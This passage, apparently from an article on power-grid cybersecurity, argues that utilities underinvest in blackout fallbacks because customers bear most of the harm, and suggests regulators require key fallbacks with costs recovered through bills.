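Even a worthwhile fallback may not get built, because the utility pays for it while its customers suffer most of the harm from a blackout. If the utility would bear only a tenth of the $150 million, preventing an attack that comes once in 50 years is worth $300,000 a year to it. CISA's acting director "strongly encouraged" operators to follow CI Fortify, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but that does not change the utility's financial incentive. Regulators could change it by requiring the most important fallbacks and letting utilities recover the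 cost through electricity bills.
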